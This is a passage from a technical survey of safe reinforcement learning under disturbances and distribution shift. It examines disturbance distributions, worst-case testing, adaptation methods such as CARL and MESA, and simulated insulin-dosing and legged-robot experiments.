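$$\int_{-1}^{1} v(w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

In this example $v(w)$ is 0 up to 0.9 and 1 beyond it. A uniform distribution puts 10% of its draws beyond 0.9. A triangular distribution centred on zero, with density $1-|w|$, puts $(1-0.9)^2 = 1\%$ there. An adversary designed to cause violations picks $w = 1$ every time.

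The table gives the share of episodes with a violation. In the last column the experimenter draws a new $w$ at each of 100 steps, and one step beyond 0.9 is enough for a violation.

| How $w$ is chosen | One value per episode | New value at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Triangular | 1% | 63% |
| Uniform | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Worst-case adversary | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed at 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

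The policy and the permitted range are the same in every row. A violation rate therefore means little without the distribution behind it.

Averaging over a list of test settings is also an implicit choice of distribution. For the walking robots, Chen and colleagues average results with motors at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of normal strength, and with the matching increases in strength. This gives a 40% loss of strength the same weight as a 10% loss, as if both were equally common. Equal weighting is fine for comparing algorithms, but the average would be a poor estimate of how a fleet of mostly healthy robots performs.

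### The distributions in use

A disturbance fixed at one value is the easiest to repeat and interpret, but it tests only that value. Researchers often test several fixed values, which gives an approximation of $v(w)$.

Uniform and Gaussian noise are easy to confuse when papers describe each by a single number. Chen and colleagues' observation disturbances include uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.058 and never exceeds 0.10 in magnitude, whereas the Gaussian noise does on 32% of draws. For reward noise, they match the standard deviations by pairing a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.5 with a uniform range of ±0.866.

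Units cause a similar problem. An error of 0.1 may be large for a joint angle but trivial for a speed, so some researchers scale the noise to how much each reading normally varies. Even then, sizes differ widely between papers, which a summary such as "robust to sensor noise" could hide. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) uses observation noise of 0.005 standard deviations, while one of the settings in *RobustRLlib* is 0.10, twenty times as much.

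When a disturbance multiplies a parameter, a uniform distribution can produce more increases than decreases. For example, if the robot's mass is multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 2, two thirds of uniform draws make the robot heavier, compared with half of the draws from a distribution that is uniform in the logarithm of the factor.

Some faults, such as a half-cheetah missing its back leg, have no meaningful size, so the experimenter chooses from a list of discrete faults. Averaging over the list requires a frequency for each fault. Experimenters usually weight the faults equally by default, although a missing leg is presumably much rarer than a loose one. In *regime switching*, the environment jumps between a few hidden conditions, such as calm and aggressive traffic, and each one persists for a while.

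*Domain randomisation* trains a policy across environments whose physical parameters $\omega$ come from a chosen distribution. In the form that *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes, the policy maximises its expected performance over that distribution. If a constrained learner treats cost in the same way, its constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim p(\omega)}\big[J_c(\pi, \omega)\big] \le d ,$$

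where $J_c(\pi,\omega)$ is the expected episodic cost in environment $\omega$. With $d = 25$, a policy can have a cost of 500 in 5% of environments and 0 in the rest and still satisfy this. If the designer samples those environments half as often, the average falls to 12.5 and the policy appears to have room for more risk. The sampling distribution is thus part of the safety requirement, even though designers tend to treat it as a training setting.

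The robust alternative replaces the average with the worst case and requires $\max_{\omega} J_c(\pi,\omega) \le d$. The policy above would exceed the limit $d$ by a factor of 20.

### A learned adversary

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against an opponent that controls the disturbance. The opponent sees each action before it responds, so the policy looks for the action with the best worst outcome:

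$$\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\; Q(s,a,d) ,$$

where $d$ here stands for the disturbance, not the cost limit. $Q$ combines two estimates, the reward the agent can still earn and how far it will stay from failure if the opponent does its worst. The safety estimate caps the reward estimate, so an action that earns a lot but leads towards failure gets a low value.

Rao and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and under several assumptions, the policy stays safe against every disturbance in the permitted set. The proof doesn't apply to their robot experiments, where neural networks approximate the values.

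The JointSAC algorithm was tested on 11 simulated control tasks with an active adversary, using five seeds and 300 episodes per seed. Its mean episodic cost was at most 0.03 on every task. PPO-Lag's mean episodic cost was between 0.25 and 4.11 on ten of the tasks, but 152.87 on the other, a version of the half-cheetah speed-limit task, with a standard deviation of 341.14 across seeds. Four seeds near zero and one near 764 would produce almost exactly these figures, so a single bad training run probably explains the high mean.

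JointSAC's results are impressive, but the adversary is also a trained neural network. A low cost shows that this adversary found few failures, and a better one might find more. Gu and colleagues provide a small example of how much the attacker matters. When a large language model chose false observations for a four-legged robot, with the noise level restricted to between 0.2 and 0.8, PPO lost more reward than it did under uniform noise from the same range.

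### How long a disturbance lasts

White noise tends to cancel out over time. If a random sideways force has a standard deviation of 0.5 and changes independently at every time step, its average over 100 time steps has a standard deviation of only 0.05, while a constant force of 0.5 still averages 0.5. This is probably why Glossop found that step disturbances did much more damage than white noise, at lower magnitudes. The agents could also survive much larger impulses than step disturbances, since an impulse lasted only two time steps.

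Redrawing a simulator parameter for each episode tests whether one policy works on many slightly different robots. It doesn't test adaptation within an episode, because the parameter then stays fixed.

An abrupt fault partway through an episode does test this, and its timing matters. Glossop's step disturbances always began two time steps into the run, so they tested the response from nearly the same position every time. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* applies one or two kicks to the robot per episode, at random moments between 10% and 90% of the way through. With random timing, the kicks hit the robot in different postures, and a policy can't learn when to brace.

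Gradual drift represents wear, a draining battery or a warming motor. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, motor strength declines steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, and in another it is 80% from the start. Both end at 80%, but the drift test is milder because motor strength averages 90%. If the robot falls after 200 steps, motor strength has only declined to 96%, so the robot is never tested at lower strengths.

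Drift can also reverse, so that old conditions return and an agent benefits from remembering them. Earlier work on continual learning typically used a sequence of abrupt task changes, but *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) changes a hidden parameter gradually, for example along a noisy sine wave. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) tests only steady decay, which keeps the total change within the limit its theory assumes, and leaves abrupt and cyclic changes to future work. Good results under slow decay are weak evidence that an agent can handle a sudden motor failure.

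For regime switching, the important number is the probability $p$ that conditions persist from one period to the next. Conditions last $1/(1-p)$ periods on average, which is 2 periods for $p = 0.5$ and 20 for $p = 0.95$. An agent that needs 10 periods to recover will often have time to do so with $p = 0.95$ but rarely with $p = 0.5$, where only about one stretch in 1,000 lasts longer than 10 periods.

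Even at $p = 0.95$, conditions change again within 10 periods in about 40% of cases. For 90% of stretches to last long enough for recovery, $p$ has to be about 0.99, which makes the average stretch about 95 periods, nearly ten times the recovery time. For the highway-merging task, Tomashevskiy plotted the probability of a violation against the time since the last change. This is a good idea, but at $p = 0.50$ nearly all the data come from the first few steps after a change.

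### How researchers set the range

The best way to choose a disturbance's range is to measure it. An engineer can weigh the loads a robot carries or record the delay in its control loop, which gives a distribution as well as a range. Chen and colleagues study a robot controlled by a model that takes camera images and instructions as input, and they mark the value they measured on the real platform for each of eight disturbances. However, measurements cover only the machines and faults that somebody has already seen.

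More often, the range is a guess. For three walking robots, Chen and colleagues change gravity, body shape and motor strength by the same 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. These round numbers are convenient, but the same percentage can be realistic for one parameter and not for another. A 40% loss of motor strength is a plausible fault, whereas a 40% change in gravity matches nowhere on Earth, where gravity varies by only about half a per cent. Such a change is at best a rough stand-in for other modelling errors.

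Severity labels can mislead for a similar reason. On a reaching task in the same study, the third severity level cuts motor strength to a tenth of normal and the fourth doubles it. Doubling is the larger change when measured as a difference (1.0 against 0.9), but a much smaller one when measured as a ratio (a factor of 2 against a factor of 10).

Researchers sometimes cap disturbances at the largest value at which the task is still solvable, because if a motor is too weak to hold a robot up, every algorithm fails and the test can't distinguish between them. In practice, they tend to count a task as solvable only if the method under study can solve it, so the range excludes the conditions in which that method is unsafe. In the worked example, a cap of 0.9 gives a violation rate of 0% under every distribution, and even against an adversary, whereas a uniform distribution over ±2 gives 55%.

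*SafeExplorer* (2026) shows how much the cut-off can matter. Its agent has a recovery policy that takes over in dangerous states. The agent was retrained on the half-cheetah with increasing levels of Gaussian noise added to every action, using ten seeds for each of the first three noise levels.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Return | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
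| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

The published table leaves out the fourth and last row as a known failure outside the method's working range, because noise of that size is comparable to the recovery policy's own actions. The accompanying text does report the result, but the table omits the row most relevant to a user whose motors are that noisy. The average number of falls is 245 over the first three rows and 598 over all four.

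### The case for and against worst-case testing

Worst-case testing requires a range of disturbances but not a distribution over them. A policy that is safe against the true worst case is safe under every distribution within that range. An adversary can also find rare failures much faster than random sampling can. If one disturbance in 10,000 causes a crash, a test with 1,000 random draws has about a 90% chance of missing it. And some disturbances come from real opponents, such as someone who feeds false readings to a sensor.

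Wan and colleagues object that methods built around the worst case produce overly conservative policies. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) raises a similar objection for drones, and proposes learning about the disturbances during flight so that the safety mechanism can be less restrictive. These objections apply mainly to training against the worst case, since testing doesn't change the policy. Even then, training needn't make the policy overly conservative. JointSAC had the highest return of the five methods on 6 of its 11 tasks.

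As a compromise, *Fuz-RL* perturbs the state at ten increasing noise levels during training and gives extra weight to bad outcomes without relying entirely on the worst one. Adding it to PPO-Lag cut violations from 58% to 38% on the drone task with changed physical parameters. This is a useful improvement, but CUP had only 12% violations without *Fuz-RL*.

A more serious weakness of worst-case tests is that their results are coarse. In the worked example, a policy that is safe up to 0.9 and one that is safe only up to 0.1 both fail 100% of the time. The results also depend on the bound. If the range were reduced to ±0.9, the better policy would pass every time. An unrestricted adversary may also combine disturbances in ways that no real fault would, for example by reversing a gust of wind at the worst moment every time.

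Researchers can avoid most of this argument by publishing the violation rate at each disturbance size and the smallest size at which an adversary can cause a violation. Readers can then apply their own distribution. In the example, the threshold of 0.9 is enough to work out every figure in the table.

Choosing disturbances is harder when several act at once, because their effects don't simply add up. Chen and colleagues found that combined disturbances were worse than any single one and cut the scores of both algorithms tested to less than half of their undisturbed levels. Four types of disturbance at ten sizes each make 10,000 combinations, which is too many to test thoroughly on most tasks. An adversary is probably most useful for searching among these combinations.

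## Separating the disturbances of training, adaptation and testing

A disturbance tests adaptation only if the agent hasn't already trained on it. A half-cheetah that trained with a disabled back leg may run safely when the same leg fails later, but it is then reusing a solution it learned in training. To measure adaptation, experimenters have to keep some conditions out of training. They also decide whether to tell the agent about the change, how much new data it gets, and whether to count violations it commits while gathering that data.

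### Inside or outside the training range

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) makes these decisions unusually explicit. Its agent, CARL, first learns in simulated source environments, where accidents do no harm. It then spends about ten episodes in a target environment, where every accident counts from the first episode. In the cart-pole task, pole lengths in the source environments are between 0.4 and 0.8. The test lengths are 0.6, inside that range, and 0.3, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, outside it. The agent never observes the length.

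CARL trains several neural networks to predict what an action will do and whether it will end in a catastrophe. In the target environment it scores each possible sequence of actions $A$ as

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A).$$

$R(A)$ is the average predicted reward, $g(A)$ is the share of networks that predict a catastrophe, summed over the planned steps, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. The networks keep training on the new data, so their predictions should improve.

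Inside the training range, the cautious agent received slightly less reward than the same kind of planner without this caution. Outside the range, it generally received more. With poles of 1.5 or longer, nearly every method had a catastrophe in every episode, and CARL's advantage was mostly that its catastrophes came later. Testing at several lengths was necessary because caution appeared useless at 0.6, and the results at 1.0 did not show where the method fails.

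Zhang and colleagues report the reward from the best episode so far, which can never fall. An agent that succeeds once and then fails nine times can therefore score as well as one that succeeds every time. The running count of catastrophes helps to distinguish these agents.

### The three phases of MESA

MESA (2021) is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good worked example because Luo and colleagues published the size of the dataset used in each phase.

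In phase 1, MESA learns to estimate risk from recorded data. The estimate is the discounted probability of a future violation, and the discount is 0.8 per step on most tasks. A violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps from now therefore has a risk of $0.8^k$. The training method is *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), which looks for parameters $\psi$ that become accurate after a small correction:

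$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

$L_i$ is the error of the risk estimate on data from environment $i$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the correction. Ordinary pooled training would minimise $\sum_i L_i(\psi)$, which favours an estimate that is accurate on average across environments before any correction.

In phase 2, MESA corrects the estimate with 500 small updates (100 in the navigation tasks) on a dataset from the test environment, and trains the recovery policy on the same data. In phase 3, the agent learns the actual task in the test environment, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, usually 0.1. Since $0.8^{10}$ is about 0.11 and $0.8^{11}$ about 0.09, an accurate estimate would trigger the recovery policy roughly ten steps before a violation that is certain to happen.

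The table shows the split for each task. A transition is one recorded time step.

| Task | Training conditions | Test condition | Transitions from the test environment | Unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20 to 25 random sets of dynamics | new draw | 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20 to 25 random sets of dynamics | new draw | 200 | 36 |
| Cart-pole | 20 pole lengths from 0.4 to 0.8 | length 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
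| Half-cheetah | 4 datasets with a dead joint | unseen joint failure | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 3 datasets with a dead joint | unseen joint failure | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The navigation tests use disturbances drawn from the training distribution, while the cart-pole test uses disturbances outside it. The distinction is unclear for dead joints, because no scale places a dead front foot between a dead back foot and a dead thigh.

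### What the results showed

MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier algorithms, at a similar return. The gains were largest on the half-cheetah and the ant. On the cart-pole it did about as well as the alternatives.

In the navigation tasks, a learner with pooled training and the same phase 2 correction had only slightly more violations than MESA. Luo and colleagues suggest that the safe behaviours there hardly change with the dynamics, particularly in the second task, so one estimate works nearly everywhere. If so, these tasks need little adaptation even though their dynamics are new. Comparisons with a pooled baseline and with a policy that doesn't adapt at all help identify such tasks. If the policy that doesn't adapt does as well as the adaptive one, the disturbance was too easy to test adaptation.

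The comparison with CARL is harder to interpret. CARL did best on the first navigation task and made little progress on the second. On the half-cheetah and the ant it hardly moved, so it generally stayed safe. Luo and colleagues suspect that its planning algorithm is the cause. In the CARL paper's half-cheetah experiment, which disabled a front foot, CARL had a return of around 1,400 and the fewest catastrophes of any method. The two results may be compatible, because the CARL paper's experiment stopped after ten episodes, when the other methods had also learned little. The methods also start with different amounts of data, since CARL was designed to enter the target environment with no data from it, whereas MESA starts phase 3 with the equivalent of 40 half-cheetah episodes.

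Luo and colleagues then kept the half-cheetah's training data but changed the test, so that a joint had between 50% and 95% of its normal power instead of none. MESA again had fewer violations and a better return than the pooled learner. They present this as a test outside the training distribution, and it is in the sense that no training robot had a partly working joint. But a joint at 70% power lies between one with no power and one with full power, and is probably easier to cope with than one with no power. The result is decent evidence that MESA handles faults of an unseen size, but much weaker evidence that it handles faults worse than those in training.

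They also varied the amount of adaptation data for the half-cheetah. A quarter of the dataset, or 10 episodes, worked almost as well as all 40. Performance dropped noticeably with an eighth of the data and was also worse with a sixteenth.

### Who pays for the adaptation data

The violation curves for MESA cover only phase 3. They exclude the 2,400 unsafe transitions in the half-cheetah's adaptation dataset and the 11,200 in the ant's, even though these come from the same damaged robots that the agent is supposed to protect.

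This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the pooled learner and Recovery RL, which learns its risk estimate from the test environment alone, both used the same dataset. It does matter for the comparison with the unconstrained agent, which didn't have that data, and for any claim about how many violations a user should expect in total.

However, adding the two counts would be wrong because they use different units. During data collection, an episode continued after a violation, so a robot lying on its head for 200 steps added 200 unsafe transitions. In phase 3, an episode ends at the first violation, so it adds at most one. Under that rule, the 40 half-cheetah episodes would have contained at most 40 violations, but they would also have provided less data. A fair total would require the same counting rule in both phases, such as counting each unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as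 one incident.

Luo and colleagues justify using this data by suggesting that accident logs from earlier deployments may already exist. The argument is sound when the accidents would have happened anyway and the logs come from the same fault on the same kind of machine. It also gets stronger with the number of machines that use the data. If $V_{\text{data}}$ is the number of incidents during collection, $V_{\text{online}}$ the number during later learning and $n$ the number of machines that reuse the data, the cost per machine is

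$$\frac{V_{\text{data}}}{n} + V_{\text{online}}.$$

With 40 incidents in the data, the first term is only 0.4 for 100 robots but 40 for a single robot. The larger value could easily outweigh whatever the better risk estimate saves.

The argument fails if the fault is new, because no logs of it exist yet. Someone has to run the damaged machine to collect them, and any violations during that run should be counted against the adaptation method, just as later ones are. MESA's adaptation data also differs from realistic accident logs because it came from a randomly initialised policy, and no operator would let a damaged robot act at random for 40 episodes. Real logs would mostly show a competent controller with few violations, and they might stop at the accident. It is not known whether MESA would adapt as well from such logs.

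The smaller datasets matter for this reason too. If violations were spread evenly, a quarter of the half-cheetah's data would contain about 600 unsafe transitions instead of 2,400, for nearly the same result. Researchers could therefore plot violations in phase 3 against violations in the adaptation data to show how many violations during adaptation it takes to prevent one in phase 3.

Other studies set the boundary differently. CARL avoids the problem by starting its count with the first target episode. The bound from Khattar and colleagues scores only the returned policy, so it leaves out even more than MESA's curves do.

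### Safety from the first test episode

Ni and Kamgarpour forbid violations on the new task but allow any number during simulated training. Their algorithm therefore uses the simulator to build its library of policies and to find one policy that is safe on every representative task.

To choose the representatives, the method draws a large number of tasks from the distribution and reduces them to a small set, so that almost any task is close to a task in the set. If the set doesn't yet cover enough of the distribution, the method doubles the number of draws and repeats the process. It also records the reward and cost that each policy should produce.

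On the real task, the agent takes the policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate, but at first it runs only the safe policy. If the observed reward or cost differs from the prediction by more than chance and estimation error allow, it discards the candidate and starts again with the next. If they agree for long enough, it begins to mix the candidate in. The first mixing weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{m}{m + 2/(1-\gamma)},$$

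where $m$ is the safe policy's margin below the limit, after an allowance for errors. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 1$, this is 1/21, or just under 5%. The worst possible candidate would miss the constraint by 10 on this scale, so the mixture would still have a margin of about 0.48. As the evidence builds up, the weight rises towards 1.

The guarantee covers only tasks from the training distribution, and it requires a very precise simulator phase. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/1,538 of the safe policy's margin, and the same $\varepsilon$ determines how closely the representatives must match the real task. If 100 representatives cover the distribution, the stated formulas require starting with about 94 million simulated tasks for a 95% guarantee. Constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, so the theorem is best read as describing how the method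 scales.

The experiments use a grid of 7 by 7 cells in which the agent doesn't always move as intended. The tasks differ only in how often this happens, which is set by a noise level between 0 and 0.5, usually near 0.3. The best route is a short one between unsafe cells when there is little noise, and a detour along the edge when there is more. On ten test tasks, the algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of three other algorithms.

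All four methods satisfied the constraint throughout, but they all started from the same safe policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simulated experience speeds up learning, but provides little evidence about whether it makes exploration safer. The designers knew in advance that the worst-case noise level in the family was 0.5, and the safe policy was optimal for that level. The guarantee would not cover a real robot with a noise level of 0.6, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave such shifts to future work.

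The constraint is again on expected cost. Entering an unsafe cell costs 10 and the limit is 1.5, so an agent that enters one at step 5 in a quarter of its episodes would satisfy the constraint, with a discounted cost of about 1.48.

Other recent work adapts without changing the agent's parameters at all. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a fixed neural network reads the record of its earlier steps and episodes and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, require

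$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_k\big] \le d \quad \text{for every test episode } k = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$. An expensive first episode can't be offset by cheap later ones, so exploration counts in full. Their training method penalises only the episodes that exceed the limit, and it adjusts the penalty according to the worst one. They test separately on navigation tasks with goals and obstacles outside the training configurations and on unseen tasks within the training range, and report better results than earlier methods. Training can enforce the limit only on the tasks it includes, though, so the limit on a new task is a goal and not a guarantee.

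*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related weakness. An in-context agent that exceeds its cost budget in one episode can correct itself in the next only in ways it learned during training. One variant therefore also raises or lowers an explicit penalty between episodes, depending on the cost just observed. This should help from the second episode on, but it can't prevent the first overrun. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield to an in-context agent and compares the shielded agent with methods that update their parameters on each new task.

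In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) apply the constraint to every state instead of to an average. Their agent estimates the probability of staying safe indefinitely, given its physical state and its current belief about which task it faces. If a proposed action would make that probability too low, a second policy chooses the action instead. This is a sensible approach to early adaptation, when the same position may be safe in one possible task and dangerous in another. On half-cheetah tasks with a speed limit, violations stayed close to zero.

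### Tuning on the test disturbance

Adaptation can look better than it is when information about the test conditions reaches the agent or its designers too early. This usually happens through tuning. If a researcher tries 20 settings, all with a true violation rate of 10%, and runs each for 100 episodes on the test disturbance, the lowest observed rate will average about 5% by luck. Running new episodes with the same disturbance would expose that error, but it would not reveal that a setting works only for that disturbance.

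MESA's risk threshold is 0.1 on most tasks but 0.3 on the first navigation task and the ant. Luo and colleagues gave the same thresholds to the pooled learner and Recovery RL, so the comparison with those two methods is fair. If they picked the thresholds based on violations in the test environment, all the violation counts would be somewhat too low. In phase 1, the pseudo-code also updates the recovery policy on the test dataset, although phase 1 uses only training environments according to the main text. This may just be a slip in notation, since meta-learning researchers often call the held-out part of each training task "test" data.

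Li and colleagues plot performance on the test tasks throughout training. Plotting this curve is harmless, but using it to choose settings or decide when to stop training would leak information about the test tasks into training.

Researchers can keep the test separate by tuning on a third group of disturbances and fixing every setting before they run the test. The half-cheetah has six motorised joints, so failures of four could be used for training, one for tuning and one for testing. Repeating this with each joint as the test joint would also show whether the result depends on which joint fails.

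### Overlapping ranges

Test tasks can be nominally new but almost identical to training tasks. In one of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent has to match a target speed between 0 and 3. The 100 training speeds and 30 test speeds come from this same range, so a test speed is typically about 0.015 from the nearest training speed. Their other benchmark has only two tasks, running forward and running backward, so there is no new direction to test. These experiments measure how well the agent identifies a familiar kind of task, which is useful but easier than coping with something new.

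*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) separates the ranges more carefully. Its method, Meta-CPO, applies meta-learning to constrained policy optimisation. In a task where a car circles among hazards, training uses 3 to 7 hazards and a circle radius of 0.7 to 1.0, and testing uses 7 to 12 hazards and a radius of 1.2 to 1.5. The cost limit also tightens from 10 to 5. Both phases can include seven hazards, but the radii never overlap, so no test task repeats a training task.

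Still, the distance to the walls is the radius multiplied by a scale factor, which runs from 0.65 to 0.75 in training and from 0.55 to 0.65 in testing. The wall distances therefore run from about 0.46 to 0.75 in training and from 0.66 to 0.98 in testing, so they overlap. The walls in a test task could be at a distance that also occurs in training, even though the radius and scale factor are both outside their training ranges.

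One can check for overlap by computing the distance from each test condition to the nearest training condition, using both the simulator's settings and the physical quantities that affect safety. Plotting violations against that distance is better than using a single label such as "unseen". CARL comes close to such a plot with its six pole lengths.

### Telling the agent what changed

An agent that receives the new pole length as an input doesn't have to work it out, which removes the hardest part of adaptation. Telling the agent when a change happens gives away less, but it still removes the need to detect the change. Such information is a leak if the real machine couldn't measure it. A robot can measure its battery voltage, so giving the agent that number is fair, but it usually can't measure the wear inside a joint, so that should usually be withheld.

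Researchers can run an exact check for hidden hints about a changed parameter by starting the agent in two environments that differ only in that parameter, with the same initial observation, empty history and random numbers. If the agent's first action differs between the two, it already has information that it could not have inferred. For a parameter that the agent openly receives, researchers can replace the input with a constant and measure how much the violation rate rises.

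The cost signal is easier to overlook. MESA records during phase 3 whether each step was unsafe, and Li and colleagues' agent receives the value of its safety constraint at every step. Simulators provide this information without sensors, but a real half-cheetah would need one to detect that its head had touched the floor, and a fault might affect that sensor too. Repeating the test with a delayed or occasionally missing cost signal would show how much the adaptation depends on it.

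## Experiments on safety after the dynamics change

Three research groups have tested whether a policy that is safe under its training conditions stays safe when the dynamics change. They tried insulin-dosing policies on new patients, removed robots' legs partway through learning, and changed a robot's mass and friction. Safety usually got worse after the change, although some agents looked safe only because they had barely learned the task.

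### Insulin policies on new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight constrained learners on simulated people with diabetes. Every five minutes the agent reads 14 numbers, including the latest glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next planned meal. It then recommends an insulin dose and an amount to eat. It can't observe the patient's sensitivity to insulin or how quickly food reaches the blood, both of which vary a lot between people.

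The simulator covers three age groups and three treatments: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained each algorithm on one simulated patient for 5 million steps, with three seeds and a cost limit of 100. They then ran the trained policies, without further learning, on nine other patients from the same group.

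They scored the policies on *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and on a *risk index*, which averages

$$10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\big]^2$$

over all glucose values $G$. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the healthy range. Low glucose is more dangerous in the short term, so the index reaches 36 at 30 mg/dL below the range but only 14 at 30 above it.

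| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
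| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but neither on the new ones. With CPO, for instance, the time outside the healthy range rose from about 3 hours a day to 5.6. PCPO, which projects each update back towards policies that meet the constraint, did no worse on the new patients because it had never learned to control glucose.

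### What the drop measures

Kwon and colleagues scored policies on clinical outcomes because the reward and cost used in training are artificial. The reward compares two-hour forecasts of the patient's risk with and without the recommended action, then adds small bonuses and penalties, such as a penalty for dosing too often. The cost is a weighted sum of penalties for glucose that is too high, too low or changing too fast. A policy might exploit quirks in these formulas without helping the patient. Total cost also grows with episode length, unlike time in range. Kwon and colleagues confirmed that policies with higher reward had more time in range, and that those with lower cost had a lower risk index.

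However, the comparison doesn't directly test the constraint the agents trained on. It doesn't include episodic costs on the new patients, so some policies may have kept these costs under 100 while missing the clinical targets. The clinical result matters more for a patient, but missing those targets is slightly different from no longer meeting the constraint.

The longer test episodes probably don't explain the drop. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes seven, but according to their appendix, Kwon and colleagues also scored the training patients over seven days. They give no one-day scores for the new patients, so the effect of episode length itself is unknown.

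The training distribution matters more. Kwon and colleagues trained on a single patient because data on real patients are scarce, but an agent that has only controlled one body can't learn which features vary between patients. Their simulator has ten patients in each age group, so they could also have trained on two or five and shown how quickly the gap closes. Because one patient is the narrowest possible training distribution, the reported drop is probably close to the largest that these algorithms would show within this population.

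The training patient was always the first in each group. If the other nine patients are harder to control, part of the drop is due to that difficulty rather than to their absence from training. Repeating the experiment with different training patients would separate the two effects.

### The predictive shield

Kwon and colleagues then put a shield between the policy and the patient. It pairs each of the insulin doses the policy is most likely to choose with every meal size and forecasts glucose over the next two hours. The forecasting model adjusts to each patient using recent readings. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or exceeds an upper threshold, the shield multiplies that action's probability by a factor between $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-15}$ and rescales the rest.

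This makes dangerous actions less likely without ruling them out. With the mildest factor, a policy that would otherwise choose a dangerous dose 90% of the time and a safe dose 10% of the time still chooses the dangerous dose about 6% of the time.

The shield helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where it raised time in range from 79% to 93% for PPO-Lag and from 82% to 95% for CPO. Gains in type 1 diabetes were smaller. Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 percentage points, but the gains in their results average 4.5 points across all eight algorithms. The higher figure roughly matches the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms whose time in range did not improve.

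PCPO's failure to improve is unsurprising, since the shield can only reweight the actions the policy generates. Among type 2 patients without a pump, TRPO-Lag gained less than one percentage point, and glucose swings widened for three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute these swings to the shield's emergency carbohydrates, which raise glucose abruptly.

They also compared it with a simpler shield, whose fixed rules resemble those in commercial insulin pumps. In type 1 diabetes, the predictive shield gave more time in range than the simple one for every algorithm, but also more low-glucose events. With CPO, switching from the simple rules to the predictive shield raised the low-glucose event rate from 1.8% to 5.5% and lowered the high-glucose rate from 7.1% to 0.2%. The predictive shield is better overall, but a patient who mainly fears low glucose might reasonably prefer the simple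 rules.

The predictive shield's safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its forecasts. Its threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 above the level of 70 where low glucose begins. If, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast overestimates glucose by at most 10 throughout the two hours, then a permitted action keeps glucose at or above 70 with at least that probability. The average error was only 2.8 mg/dL in the main accuracy test, but a separate test by patient group found average errors between 8 and 30. The average error was above 10 in five of the nine groups, and largest for children with type 1 diabetes, so a margin of 10 gives those groups little assurance. The shield also switches off its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it overreact.

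Part of the shield's advantage may come from the data used to train its forecasting model. The model was trained on 15 days of simulated data for each age group, and it is unclear from the description whether those data included the nine test patients. If they did, the shield was using a model trained on patients who were absent from the policies' training.

### Robots that lose and regain legs

Coursey and colleagues let their agents keep learning after each change. Besides the damaged half-cheetah, they used a four-legged "ant" that loses either its front or its back legs, and a robot arm that closes a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer. The arm trains on each task for two million steps, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lies flat.

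Because old conditions return, the experiment can measure *forgetting*. Let $R_{\text{end}}$ be the average return over the last 20 episodes of a stage, and $R_{\text{back}}$ the average over the first 20 when the same condition comes back. Then

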